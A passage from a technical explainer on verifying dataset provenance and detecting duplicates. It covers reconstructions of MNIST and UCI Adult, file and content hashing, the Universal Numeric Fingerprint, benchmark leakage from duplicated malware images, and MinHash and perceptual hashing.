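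The final version, QMNIST, is very close to the original. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the differences between matching training images, after correcting for shifts, are as follows:

| Measure | Minimum | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₂ distance | 0 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 17.3 |
| Largest difference in any pixel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

An image at the median on both measures would have about 76 of its 784 pixels off by one grey level. In 147 of the 60,000 training images, the whole digit is one pixel out of place, because its centre of gravity lay almost on the boundary between two pixels and the tiny errors moved it across. QMNIST and MNIST therefore contain the same records, but some of their pixel values differ.

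These distances are for the training images, which Yadav and Bottou had used to tune their processing. The test images are a fairer check because they weren't used for tuning, but the paper reports error rates for them, not distances. A neural network trained on MNIST misclassified 0.82% of the original test images and 0.81% of the rebuilt ones. Similar scores alone wouldn't be convincing, as the first reconstruction had shown. The match on the training images is still strong evidence, because one set of processing rules had to reproduce 60,000 different images.

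The reconstruction even reproduces a defect. A factor of 0.99 in the old resizing code left faint repeating patterns in the dark parts of thick strokes. The spacing of the patterns depends on the size of the input image, so Yadav and Bottou could work out that MNIST's creators had doubled the resolution of small images before shrinking them. Someone processing the same digits independently would be unlikely to produce the same defect.

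Yadav and Bottou never worked out how the creators turned the final grey values into whole numbers. MNIST has noticeably more pixels with the value 128 than QMNIST and fewer with the value 255, and they couldn't think of a reasonably simple procedure that would produce this difference.

Because the recipe covers the full test set, Yadav and Bottou could also rebuild the 50,000 lost test digits. No published images of these digits exist for comparison, so confidence in them rests on how well the same processing reproduced the published ones. The network that misclassified 0.82% of the original test images misclassified 1.08% of the lost ones. Other models also did slightly worse on the lost images, although the gap for a single model was often within the margin of error. The models' ranking hardly changed, and the best model remained the best. Yadav and Bottou concluded that 25 years of repeated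 use had made MNIST scores slightly too good but had done little harm to comparisons between models.

### Tables without reliable labels

UCI Adult is a table of 48,842 people that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. An identical dataset is called "Census Income". The documentation names the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could refer to several Census Bureau products. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used the documentation of a related dataset to trace the table to the 1994 Current Population Survey.

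More than 400 survey columns might correspond to the 15 in UCI Adult, so Ding and colleagues matched the 15 one at a time. They searched for likely columns by keyword, translated the survey's codes into UCI Adult's codes by hand, and looked for each Adult row's nearest match in the survey. They accepted a column only if every Adult row had an exact match on that column and every column already accepted. Each new column made a false match less likely, because the same survey row had to match on all of them.

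Thirteen of the 15 columns matched exactly. The native country column matched only after Ding and colleagues changed Russia and Guyana to "unknown", and they couldn't explain why that was necessary. They never found an exact match for the remaining column, a statistical weight that the Census Bureau assigns to each person. UCI Adult's creators had used this weight to choose whom to include, which probably explains why the rebuilt table has 49,531 rows, 689 more than the original.

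This is excellent evidence that the data came from that survey. It is weaker evidence about individual people, because the published procedure, unlike the Hungarian algorithm, allows one survey row to match several Adult rows. Two people with the same age, job and other details could both match the same survey row.

The rebuilt table also contains each person's actual income, so Ding and colleagues could try thresholds other than $50,000. They found that a model's measured fairness, and the effect of methods meant to improve it, varied substantially with the threshold.

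Repeating the processing on the raw files can identify a derived dataset even if its rows have no labels. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, examined the data behind a method for predicting which cancer patients would respond to a drug. The published file contained measurements of gene activity in 22 cancer cell lines, but didn't label the columns (cell lines) or the rows (genes). After some experimentation, Baggerly and Coombes worked out that the file's publishers had taken logarithms, adjusted every row to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, reversed the logarithm, and rounded to two decimal places. They did the same to the raw data and checked the correlation between every row in one file and every row in the other.

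All 8,958 rows matched perfectly. Setting the mean and variance uses up two of the 22 values in each row, as the smallest and largest values did in the four-number example, which leaves 20 per row, or about 179,000 in total. Genes don't vary independently, so these values aren't all independent evidence, but the match still can't be a coincidence.

The match also identified the cell lines, which showed that the publishers had reversed the labels "sensitive" and "resistant". The file labelled the cell line NCI/ADR-RES as sensitive to the drug doxorubicin, also known as adriamycin, but the line's name is short for "adriamycin resistant". At the time, doctors in clinical trials were using predictions from the same method to choose patients' treatments.

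### When no record of the processing survives

Yadav and Bottou had two paragraphs to start from, but sometimes nobody has recorded a dataset's history. Recovering that history is a research problem known as provenance reconstruction. Magliacane and Groth describe it in *Repurposing Benchmark Corpora for Reconstructing Provenance* as generating plausible hypotheses about the past from the data's content and sometimes its metadata.

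In *Provenance as data mining*, Deolalikar and Laffitte (2009) tried an early version on about 15,000 documents from Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories. Their program grouped documents with similar wording and ordered each group by creation date. When they tested it on finished papers, nearly all the documents it listed as earlier drafts or sources really were. They couldn't be sure it had found them all, because nobody had a complete list. Similarity and dates are weaker evidence than a replay, since two documents can be similar without either being made from the other.

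Researchers need data with a known history to measure what a program misses. Magliacane and Groth found that existing collections often included the histories but not the data, so they looked for substitutes in other fields. One collection of 1,804 suspicious documents contains 5,000 cases of plagiarism, with the source passage marked for each. Another consists of video clips that researchers altered with one or more of ten known transformations, such as cropping and compression. The correct answers are known in both collections, but people who reuse data aren't limited to ten transformations.

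Shraga and Miller (2023), in *Explaining Dataset Changes for Semantic Data Versioning with Explain-Da-V (Technical Report)*, address the narrower problem of finding the transformation that turned one version of a table into another. Their program, Explain-Da-V, requires as input which version came first and which rows and columns correspond, so the tables must already be aligned. For a new column of numbers, it fits formulas that can include powers, logarithms, and whole-column quantities such as the minimum and maximum, so it can handle the rescaling in the four-number example. For categories, it fits decision trees, which sort records by a series of yes-or-no questions. For text, it searches possible sequences of edits.

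To test the program, Shraga and Miller made 342 versions of five well-known tables, with 1,702 recorded changes. They set aside 20% of each table and applied the same changes to it. On the main part, the program's average score for reproducing the changes was 73% to 93%, depending on the table, compared with 23% to 44% for earlier tools. On the part set aside, it was 60% to 83%. Some of the transformations fit the data they were derived from but were not the right ones, so a replay should test a formula on records that weren't used to choose it.

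In one failed case, the original table listed each film's genres, separated by commas, and a new column gave the number of genres. The program could count the commas but couldn't then add one, so it returned a decision tree that predicted the number of genres from the film's rating and was right 65% of the time. An auditor should treat a formula like that as a failed replay, even if its score is high.

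Searching for a transformation before the records are aligned is even riskier. *MetaJoin* (2025), which describes a program for linking tables, warns that scoring transformations by average similarity can favor ones that change the data too much. Cutting every name down to its first letter, for example, would make two unrelated lists of people look very similar. To avoid this, the paper's program checks whether the values in two columns are each other's closest match.

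### Where replay breaks down

Rebuilding a dataset can fail even with the right raw files. *Reproducibility in critical care* (2017) tried to rebuild the datasets for 38 experiments from 28 published studies, all of which had used the same database of intensive care patients. In half of the experiments, the rebuilt dataset was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one, and the largest difference was 11,767 patients. The source was known in every case, but the descriptions of how patients were chosen were too vague to follow.

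Random choices cause a similar problem. A program can repeat a random selection only if its user kept the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Without the seed, an auditor can still match each published record to its source. Yadav and Bottou did this for the first 5,001 MNIST test images, which seem to be a random selection from digits written by 250 students. If a developer added random noise to the values, an auditor without the seed can match the records only approximately.

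When the collector's original files are lost, as they are for some of the rescaled series in the UCR archive, rebuilding the dataset can't verify any processing done before the earliest surviving files were made.

Manual edits follow no general rule, so they usually appear as a few exceptions to a transformation that otherwise works. Adding a special rule for each exception weakens the proof, because enough special rules can turn any file into any other. An exception is more credible if other evidence supports it. For example, the duplicate zero is in NIST's collection twice, and UCI Adult's documentation doesn't list Russia or Guyana among the possible countries. An auditor should count the exceptions without such support and report them separately.

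Finally, different transformations can give the same output, or nearly the same. Shraga and Miller describe a column in which someone had divided each film's rating by the sum of all the ratings. The sum was 33.4, so "divide by the sum" and "divide by 33.4" reproduce the column equally well, and telling them apart requires a second table with a different sum. In another case, their program found both a square root and a quadratic formula for the same column. The two give nearly identical results for ratings between 6 and 10; for a rating of 9, the square root gives 3 and the quadratic gives 3.02.

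This ambiguity matters less for showing that two datasets contain the same records, because either formula links each derived value to the same raw value. But it matters a great deal for working out what the developers did or rebuilding lost records. In the film example, the divisor is 33.4, the sum of the four ratings that remained after someone deleted a fifth film. Rescaling before the deletion would have made the divisor 42.2, so the deletion came first. If the deleted film had had no rating, both orders would have given the same column, and replaying the steps could not have shown which order the developers used.

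## Testing for exact identity with hashes

Many copies don't need a replay, because whoever republished the data changed nothing or changed only the file format. For these copies, an auditor can first compare hashes of the stored files. If those differ, the auditor can rewrite both datasets in a canonical form (one agreed way of writing the same content) and compare hashes of the results.

### Comparing the stored files

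Data repositories commonly use two hash functions, MD5 and SHA-256. MD5 produces 128 bits, which repositories usually print as 32 characters, and SHA-256 produces 256 bits, or 64 characters. With either function, changing one byte of a file changes the value completely. The chance of an accidental match is negligible even at 128 bits. For n different files, the probability that any two get the same value is about n² / 2¹²⁹, which is less than 1 in 10²⁰ for a billion files. But since 2004, researchers have known how to deliberately construct two different files with the same MD5 value, so SHA-256 is the better choice if anyone might have a reason to deceive the auditor.

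Sometimes an auditor can compare files without downloading them. Git LFS, an extension of the version-control program Git, keeps large files outside the repository. According to GitHub's *About Git Large File Storage*, the repository contains a small pointer file in place of each one. The Git LFS specification requires every pointer to include the file's SHA-256 value and its size in bytes, and to be smaller than 1,024 bytes. An auditor who finds the same SHA-256 value in two pointers has therefore matched two files, however large, by reading less than 2 kilobytes. This works only if both hosts publish the same kind of hash. Zenodo's 32-character value for the IEEEPPG test file can't be compared with a SHA-256 value, so the auditor would have to download at least one of the files.

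A file hash can also confirm that an altered file has been restored exactly. MOTIF, a collection of 3,095 malicious Windows programs, has two fields in every file set to zero so that the programs can't run. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) restored the original values, and 3,091 of the files then had the same MD5 hash as the original program. This check requires only the hashes of the original programs, not the programs themselves.

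Equal file hashes show only that two files have the same bytes. ACNE04 is a set of 1,457 photographs for grading the severity of acne. Shahriar, Mridha and Islam (2026), in *LENS-GRF*, compared the photographs' SHA-256 hashes and found 15 pairs of identical files in which the two copies were in different sets (training, validation or test). Ten of these pairs had one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. In five of the 15, the two copies had different severity grades. A photograph's grade is given by the folder it is in, so the file's hash doesn't cover it.

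Shahriar and colleagues caution that equal hashes don't show whether the other patients in the training and test sets are different people, and that images with different hashes may still be recropped copies, photographs from the same session, or separate photographs of the same person. They found no identical files between ACNE04 and a second acne collection, but didn't treat this as proof that the collections share no patients.

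The hash check on the video dataset Ampe-DB has the same limitation. *Ampe-DB* (Biney and Aboah, 2026) describes 637 clips of 15 people playing a Ghanaian jumping game, but the clips have only 557 distinct SHA-256 values, so 80 are repeats under new identifiers. Biney and Aboah kept the repeats and put identical files in the same part of the split. A model that used the video images then scored 0.955 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.418 when the split also kept the pairs of players in the test set out of the training set, which grouping identical files had not done. Biney and Aboah call their values "content hashes", but they computed them from whole video files, so a clip re-saved at lower quality would count as new.

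Unequal file hashes are even less informative, because trivial differences can cause them. *Prevention of data duplication for high throughput sequencing repositories* (Gabdank, Chan and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from ENCODE, a public collection of genomic data. The curators first compared MD5 values of compressed files. But the compression program gzip writes the time into the start of the file by default, so compressing the same data twice gives two different values. The curators now decompress each file before hashing it.

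### Hashing the content

Decompression removes only one kind of irrelevant difference. A content hash, which is a hash of the canonical form, removes all the differences that the auditor has decided to ignore. The following procedure does this for tables:

```
function record_hashes(file, reader, rules):
    hashes = empty multiset
    for row in reader.parse(file):        # delimiter, encoding, column names
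        fields = []
        for column in rules.columns:      # one agreed order
            value = row[column]
            if value in reader.missing_codes[column]:
                fields.append(null)
            else if rules.type[column] is number:
                fields.append(number(value, rules.digits))  # no trailing zeros
            else:
                fields.append(normalise_text(value))
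        hashes.add(SHA256(UTF8(JSON(fields))))
    return hashes

match = record_hashes(A, reader_A, rules) == record_hashes(B, reader_B, rules)
```

Each file has its own reader, which handles that file's column separator, text encoding, headings and codes for missing values. Both files share the same rules for column order, column types and numeric precision. The program writes the records as JSON, a standard text format that puts quotation marks around text and commas between fields. Without these boundaries, a record with the fields 1 and 23 would look the same as one with the fields 12 and 3. The program must also write the JSON in exactly the same way every time, because an extra space would change the hash.

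Suppose that two files contain pressure readings from pigs. File A has commas between the columns:

```
pig,session,pressure
12,before,1
12,before,1
13,after,2.5
```

File B has semicolons, a different column order, a different row order and extra zeros:

```
pressure;pig;session
2.50;13;after
1.0;12;before
1.0;12;before
```

The rules put the columns in the order pig, session, pressure. The procedure then gives these results, where h₁ and h₂ stand for the two SHA-256 values:

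| Canonical record | Hash | Times in A | Times in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[12,"before",1]` | h₁ | 2 | 2 |
| `[13,"after",2.5]` | h₂ | 1 | 1 |

The files match, although their file hashes would differ. The program compares the row hashes as a multiset, a collection that ignores order but counts repeats. An ordinary set would also ignore repeats. If a file C contained one reading from pig 12 and two identical readings from pig 13, it would have the same set of row hashes and the same number of rows as A, but a different multiset.

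A dataset's curator can publish a single value for the whole dataset by sorting the record hashes and hashing the sorted list. Altering one record changes this combined value completely, so the individual hashes are still worth keeping to show which record changed and how many others still match.

### How a canonical form causes errors

Each rule in a canonical form specifies differences to ignore. Ignoring too much will make different data match, and ignoring too little will prevent copies of the same data from matching.

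| Choice | A false match | A missed match |
|---|---|---|
| Number precision | Rounding to whole numbers merges 6.9 and 7.2 | Keeping eight decimal places separates 0.12345678 from a copy rounded to 0.123457 |
| Data type | Reading codes as numbers merges `007` and `7` | Reading numbers as text separates `7` from `7.0` |
| Text | Ignoring capitals merges `US` and `us` | An é can be one character, or an e followed by an accent |
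| Missing values | Treating `NA` as missing erases the country code for Namibia | One file has `999` for an unknown age and the other has a blank |
| Columns included | Leaving out the labels merges tables with different labels | Including arbitrary row numbers separates identical records |
| Column names | Ignoring names merges two tables with a pair of headings swapped | Requiring the same names separates `sex` from `gender` |
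| Row order | Ignoring order merges a time series with a shuffled version of it | Keeping order separates a table from a sorted copy |

Some of these matches are errors only for certain purposes. For datasets such as Worms and WormsTwoClass, which have different labels, the solution is to compute one hash with the labels and one without. If only the hash without labels matches, the data are the same but the labels differ.

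If each row of a time series file is one reading, a multiset of rows loses the order of the readings, which is most of the information. The record should then be the whole series, with its readings in order. The program can still ignore the order in which different series appear in the dataset.

Auditors should set the rules for a match before they compare the data, because loosening the rules until two datasets match proves little about whether they are the same.

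### The Universal Numeric Fingerprint

Published content hashes are useful only if everyone computes them by the same rules, because different rules give different hashes for the same table. *A Proposed Standard for the Scholarly Citation of Quantitative Data* (Altman and King, 2007) called for every dataset citation to include a Universal Numeric Fingerprint (UNF), a hash of the data in a standard canonical form. A reader could then check that a file contained the cited data, even if an archive had since renumbered it or converted it to another format.

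The fingerprint is now part of Dataverse, a program for running data repositories. Dataverse Project's *UNF Version 6*, which still carries a warning that it is a draft, gives the steps:

1. Round each number to seven significant digits and write it in exponential notation with no trailing zeros. The number 1 becomes `+1.e+`, −300 becomes `-3.e+2` and 0.00073 becomes `+7.3e-4`.
2. Encode each piece of text in UTF-8 and cut it off after 128 characters.
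3. Write dates as year, month and day. If the time zone of a reading is known, convert the time to UTC and add a `Z`.
4. Replace each missing value with three null bytes (bytes with the value zero).
5. Add a line ending and a null byte after every value that isn't missing. Join the values of one column in row order, compute the SHA-256 value, and shorten it to 128 bits. Print it with the prefix `UNF:6:`, which identifies the version.
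6. If the table has more than one column, sort the columns' fingerprints, treat the sorted list as a column of text, and apply the procedure again. Do the same with the fingerprints of files to get one for a dataset with several files.

For example, a column containing 1.23456789, a missing value and 0 becomes `+1.234568e+`, three null bytes and `+0.e+`. Its published fingerprint is `UNF:6:Do5dfAoOOFt4FSj0JcByEw==`.

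Because the last step sorts, the order of the columns doesn't affect the fingerprint. The order of the rows still does, so the two pig tables would get different fingerprints even though they contain the same records. No step uses the column names, so the fingerprint would stay the same if someone swapped the headings "before treatment" and "after treatment" over two columns of numbers.

The rounding hides any difference beyond the seventh significant digit. This is usually harmless for measurements but can be serious for identification numbers. If a table stores patient numbers as numeric values, patients 12345678 and 12345681 both become `+1.234568e+7`. Two tables with the same measurements from different patients could therefore have the same fingerprint. The limit on text causes a similar problem for language-model data. If two datasets had the same number of rows and every prompt in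 both began with the same 128 characters of instructions, their prompt columns would have the same fingerprint even if the questions that followed were different.

Rounding also fails to match some copies that differ only in precision, because a single value that rounds differently changes the fingerprint. The two copies of the UCR data have six and eight decimal places. The value 1.23456789 would become 1.234568 in both, but 0.12345678 would become 0.123457 in the six-place copy and 0.1234568 in the eight-place copy, since the zero before the decimal point doesn't count as a significant digit.

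No choice of precision completely solves this problem, because two numbers can be very close and still round in different directions. At seven digits, 1.23456849 and 1.23456851 become 1.234568 and 1.234569, while 1.23456751 and 1.23456849, which are 49 times as far apart, both become 1.234568. Suppose a conversion between programs shifts every value by a thousandth of the rounding step. If the values are independent and spread evenly, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing a rounding boundary. In a table of 10,000 values, about ten would cross, and the chance that none did would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A hash of rounded values can therefore confirm that two large tables agree, but a mismatch may mean only that they differ by tiny amounts.

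Altman and King describe the fingerprint as independent of file format. The current overview, Dataverse Project's *Universal Numerical Fingerprint (UNF)*, likewise says that the same data will have the same value whether stored in the statistics program SPSS or Stata. Times are an exception because Stata stores them without a time zone and the programming language R always stores them with one. Converting a table containing times between the two therefore changes its fingerprint. The Dataverse Project considers this correct because adding a time zone changes the meaning of the data, but an auditor looking for copies would consider it a missed match.

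Programming errors can have the same effect. Dataverse Project's *UNF Version 5* reports that the software didn't always follow its own specification, so a correct implementation would produce different fingerprints for some datasets. The version 6 instructions could also mislead programmers. They require rounding, but their example for pi at five digits is `+3.1415e+`, which is truncated. Another rule omits trailing zeros from the exponent. If a programmer took this literally, 10 and 10 billion would both become `+1.e+1`. The rule presumably means leading zeros. Before relying on a new implementation, an auditor should run it on the project's published examples.

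Durbin (2019) explains in *How does UNF (and MD5) work in Dataverse?*, a discussion among Dataverse users, that the software computes a UNF fingerprint only for tables it has successfully imported. Many files therefore have no UNF, but every file gets an MD5 value.

Altman and King point out that a repository can publish a hash of confidential data, because nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Two hospitals could therefore compare hashes to find out whether they held the same table, without showing it to each other. Publishing a hash is safe for a large table but less so for single records. If a record contains only an age, a sex and a diagnosis, someone could hash every possible combination and see which one matches.

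### Different programs, identical images

Malware researchers often train image classifiers on pictures of programs, usually byteplots, in which each byte becomes a grey pixel. Benchmark makers normally remove duplicates by hashing the program files. Larson and Leach audited ten of these benchmarks and also hashed the decoded pixels, which are the classifier's input.

Two of the largest benchmarks had no repeated file hashes but many repeated images. MalVis has about 1.3 million images of Android apps, and 15.6% of them had at least one pixel-identical copy. MaleX has about 1.04 million Windows programs, and 13.3% of their images had such a copy. Two Android apps that differ only in version number and signing certificate (which identifies the publisher) have different file hashes, but their images show the same code.

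Identical images are duplicates for the classifier, but they may come from different programs, because an image may show only part of a program or summarise it. Virus-MNIST shows only the first kilobyte of each file, and 35.7% of its images have an exact copy. In MaleX, 17,317 images belong to groups of identical images that include both malware and harmless programs. A classifier that gives the same answer for identical images must misclassify some of them.

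The duplication rate also depends on how the benchmark converts programs into images. MaleX includes a second image of every program, based on how often each pair of bytes occurs. Only 6.4% of these images have an exact copy, compared with 13.3% of the byteplots. Duplication rates measured with any content hash likewise depend on the form of the data being hashed.

To see how much the copies affected accuracy, Larson and Leach retrained classifiers on seven smaller benchmarks. MalVis and MaleX were too large to retrain on repeatedly, so there is no measured drop for either of them. For each of the seven, the researchers compared an ordinary random split with one that kept a single image from every group of copies. They removed near copies as well as exact ones, using a perceptual hash, which gives similar images similar values. The table shows the results for one classifier, ResNet-50, with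 95% confidence intervals for the drops:

| Benchmark | Images with an exact copy | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, copies removed | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 15.1% | 99.61% | 99.11% | 0.49 ± 0.57 |
| Dumpware10 | 0% | 97.98% | 96.69% | 1.30 ± 1.44 |
| AndroDex | 35.7% | 96.31% | 92.66% | 3.65 ± 1.00 |
| Virus-MNIST | 35.7% | 92.30% | 87.05% | 5.25 ± 2.03 |
| MaleVis | 7.3% | 96.40% | 90.28% | 6.12 ± 2.45 |
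| MalNet-Tiny | 16.9% | 78.73% | 70.28% | 8.44 ± 1.93 |
| MOTIF | 2.2% | 63.43% | 52.91% | 10.52 ± 2.23 |

Accuracy fell on all seven, though two of the drops could be due to chance. MalNet-Tiny is the clearest case against relying on file hashes. All its file hashes are unique, so deduplicating by file hash would remove nothing and the 8.44-point difference would remain.

The drops reflect more than the effect of exact copies. MOTIF has few exact copies but the largest drop, which suggests that near copies caused most of it. Removing copies also left fewer images for training, which could have lowered accuracy by itself. Larson and Leach tested this by restoring copies of the remaining training images while still excluding any copy of a test image. On the five affected benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the result without copies. The drops therefore came mainly from test images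 that had a copy in the training set.

Malimg showed no significant drop, even though Larson and Leach's audit found that about a third of its test images had an exact or near copy in the training data. This conflicts with their statement that the two benchmarks with no significant drop had little or no overlap between training and test data. A better explanation, which they give elsewhere, is that Malimg is easy. A simple method using tiny versions of the images gets 98.4% right, so a classifier gains little from having seen a copy.

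### Patients and sequencing runs

Choosing what to leave out of a hash is especially important for medical images. Hospitals and archives remove personal details before publishing a scan, and two organisations may do this separately for the same patient. The patient then appears under two codes, and the files differ even though the images are the same. The Cancer Imaging Archive, a public collection of cancer scans, looks for such cases with an MD5 hash of the pixels alone. *Reengineering Workflow for Curation of DICOM Datasets* (Bennett, Smith and colleagues, 2018) describes how its curators do this.

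A single matching image is weak evidence that two datasets are the same. Blank images of the same size have identical pixels, as do copies of the standard test patterns that technicians use to check equipment. Scanners may also copy one image into a new series to show where the other images were taken. The curators therefore ignore known blanks and test patterns and look for many matching images in the same two or three series.

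In one case, Bennett and colleagues found three series, of 195, 187 and 199 images, that had 186 images in common. Someone had renumbered the slice positions in two of them. The researchers inferred that all three had been cut from one original series of 206 images. A single hash for each series would have missed the connection, because no two series were identical. Hashing the images separately revealed both the common source and the parts that each series lacked.

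The curators also examined 1,948 pixel hashes that each occurred in exactly two files, and found four patients whose data appeared twice. One had taken part in two studies, so both entries were legitimate. The other three patients' data had been duplicated by mistake, and for two of them the same data were in both a training set and a test set. The comparison showed that two codes belonged to the same patient without identifying the patient.

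ENCODE's curators can't catch most of their duplicates by hashing the decompressed files. A sequencing file in the FASTQ format contains millions of reads, which are short stretches of genetic sequence, each with its own name. A laboratory may resubmit the same reads in a different order, with slightly different names, or with some missing, and any of these changes gives the file a new hash. Comparing multisets of read hashes would ignore the order, and leaving the names out of the hashes would ignore the renaming, but Gabdank and colleagues consider it impractical to compare every read across more than 51,000 files.

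The curators instead look for signs that two files came from the same sequencing run. By default, the software on a common type of sequencing machine gives each read a name that includes the flow cell (the slide on which the machine reads the DNA), the lane of that slide, and a short tag for the sample. The curators' program lists each distinct combination of these details, along with whether the read is the first or second of a pair, and discards everything specific to a single read. This short list is called a FASTQ signature. Two files that share an entry are probably duplicates, even if one has fewer reads or has them in a different order.

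The signature is evidence of where the reads came from, not a hash of the reads themselves. If a laboratory divided the reads from one lane between two files, the files would have the same signature but no reads in common. The method also misses duplicates if the laboratory changed the relevant part of the names, and it has trouble with files from older software that used a different format.

By October 2017, the curators had identified 2,941 duplicates among 52,421 FASTQ files (5.6%). The file-hash comparisons missed most of them. The signatures found many more, but the curators found 285 only by checking the files by hand.

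## Finding partial and altered copies

Hashes of individual records can still match when two datasets share only some of their data, but not when someone has cropped the images or reworded the text. To find partial copies, an auditor needs to measure how much two datasets overlap. Finding altered copies also requires comparing records with a method whose result changes only slightly when a record is slightly changed.

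### Jaccard similarity and containment

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct records that two datasets share, divided by the number of distinct records in either of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

It is 1 if the datasets have the same records and 0 if they have none in common. Containment divides the shared records by the size of just one dataset:

C(A in B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

Suppose dataset A has 100 records, dataset B has 1,000, and all of A's records are also in B. The two datasets share 100 records and have 1,000 distinct records between them, so their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1. But the containment of A in B is 100/100, or 1, which shows that A is a subset of B. The containment of B in A is 0.1, so an auditor who reports containment should always say which dataset is contained in which.

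Lowering the threshold for Jaccard similarity doesn't really solve this problem, because the similarity can never exceed the size of the smaller dataset divided by the size of the larger. The earlier figure of 37.95% is a containment, the share of Omni-MATH problems that are also in Caco-1.3M. Caco-1.3M is so much larger that the Jaccard similarity of the two is about 0.0013, which most people would dismiss as noise.

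Containment can mislead when the smaller dataset is tiny or its records are very common. For example, three on-and-off appliance records from ElectricDevices could all have exact matches in an unrelated dataset, giving a containment of 1. Reports of containment should therefore include the number of shared records.

### Estimating overlap with MinHash

Collections of text for language models can contain many millions of documents, and comparing every document with every other in full would take far too long. Andrei Broder devised MinHash in 1997 to find nearly identical web pages. It reduces each text to a short list of numbers, from which a program can estimate Jaccard similarity:

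1. Break the text into overlapping pieces, often called shingles. With pieces of three words, "how many apples does Ann have left today" gives "how many apples", "many apples does" and so on, for a total of six.
2. Apply a hash function to every piece and keep only the smallest value.
3. Do the same with other hash functions, k in all. The k smallest values, one from each function, make up the text's signature.
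4. Compare the signatures of two texts position by position. The share of positions where they agree is the estimate of the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of pieces.

Suppose a second text asks "how many apples does Ben have left today". The two texts have nine distinct pieces between them, shown here with invented values for three hash functions:

| Piece | Text | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
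|---|---|---|---|---|
| how many apples | Both | 52 | 63 | 44 |
| many apples does | Both | 17 | 40 | 81 |
| apples does Ann | Ann | 88 | 12 | 67 |
| does Ann have | Ann | 34 | 95 | 23 |
| Ann have left | Ann | 71 | 58 | 90 |
| apples does Ben | Ben | 60 | 77 | 15 |
| does Ben have | Ben | 25 | 31 | 72 |
| Ben have left | Ben | 93 | 84 | 38 |
| have left today | Both | 46 | 29 | 56 |

The text about Ann has the signature 17, 12, 23, and the text about Ben has 17, 29, 15. The signatures agree in one of three positions, so the estimate is 1/3. The texts share three of their nine pieces, so the true value is also 1/3.

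The method works because a good hash function puts the nine pieces in an effectively random order, so each is equally likely to have the smallest value. If the piece with the smallest value is in both texts, both signatures get that value; otherwise, the signatures differ. The chance that they agree is therefore the number of shared pieces divided by the number of distinct pieces, which is the Jaccard similarity.

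The standard error of the estimate is

√(J(1 − J) / k).

For the two texts about apples, the standard error is about 0.27 with three hash functions, so the estimate matched the true similarity by luck. With 200 functions, the standard error falls to about 0.033, and roughly 95% of estimates would be between 0.27 and 0.40. Halving that error would take 800 functions.

Changing one word out of eight reduced the similarity to 1/3 because that word was in three of the six pieces. Shorter pieces would make the measure less sensitive to small edits but would also produce more matches between unrelated texts.

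To compare whole datasets instead of texts, the program can treat each record as a piece. If the sizes of the datasets are known, the estimated Jaccard similarity also gives an estimate of containment:

C(A in B) = J(|A| + |B|) / ((1 + J)|A|).

For the datasets with 100 and 1,000 records, J is 0.1 and the formula correctly gives a containment of 1. But with 200 hash functions, an estimate of J that is one standard error too low would give a containment of only about 0.8. If B had 100,000 records, J would be 0.001, and there would be an 82% chance that none of the 200 positions agreed. The estimate would then be zero even though every record of A was in B. Looking up each of A's record hashes in B is a better way to find small subsets.

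A million texts form about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to compare one by one, even with short signatures. Programs therefore often divide each signature into bands and compare two texts only if they agree on every value in at least one band. With 20 bands of five values, the chance that a program compares two texts with Jaccard similarity J is 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰. That is more than 99.9% if J is 0.8, about 47% if J is 0.5, and less than 1% if J is 0.2.

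### Perceptual hashing and Hamming distance

A perceptual hash is designed to give similar images similar values. A simple one shrinks each image to a small grid, finds the median brightness of the cells, and writes 1 for every cell brighter than the median and 0 for the rest. The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions where their bits differ.

In this invented example, a grid of nine cells is read row by row. The brighter copy adds 40 to every cell. The cropped copy is missing the left edge, so each cell shows a part of the picture that was further to the right.

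| Image | Brightness of the cells | Median | Hash | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 20, 80, 15, 50, 90, 12, 60, 95 | 50 | 001001011 | 0 |
| Brighter copy | 50, 60, 120, 55, 90, 130, 52, 100, 135 | 90 | 001001011 | 0 |
| Cropped copy | 20, 80, 85, 50, 90, 88, 60, 95, 92 | 85 | 000011011 | 2 |

Making the image brighter raises the cells and their median by the same amount, so the hash doesn't change. Cropping the image changes which part of the picture falls in each cell, which changes two of the nine bits.

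### Half a million medical scans

Kirchhoff and colleagues used a three-dimensional version of this hash to look for copies among 564,885 scans from their 1,034 public datasets. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Resample each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096 cells.
2. Compare each cell with the median to get a hash of 4,096 bits.
3. Use Annoy, a program that quickly finds approximate nearest neighbours, to list the hashes likely to be closest to each scan's own.
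4. Calculate the Hamming distance to each of these and keep the pairs that differ in no more than 100 bits, or 2.4% of the total.
5. Draw a graph that connects any two datasets with a matching pair of scans.

The third step avoids about 160 billion comparisons but could miss some matches. To find out how many, Kirchhoff and colleagues exhaustively compared the hashes of 50,000 randomly sampled scans. For 5,552 of them, another dataset had a scan within 100 bits, and Annoy had found the closest such scan in 5,539 cases, or 99.8%.

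The researchers identified 118,487 duplicate pairs. They found only 56,051 of these (47%) with the standard perceptual hash, including 44,727 pairs whose hashes were identical. They found the other 62,436 by adapting the procedure to particular datasets, for example by limiting the range of brightness values before hashing, and by tracing overlaps manually. They give a single total for these two methods, so it isn't clear how many pairs depended on someone knowing the datasets' history.

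Counting pairs overstates the duplication, because four copies of one scan form six pairs. Altogether, 64,888 scans had at least one duplicate. Removing the 40,635 surplus copies left 524,250 scans, a reduction of 7.2%.

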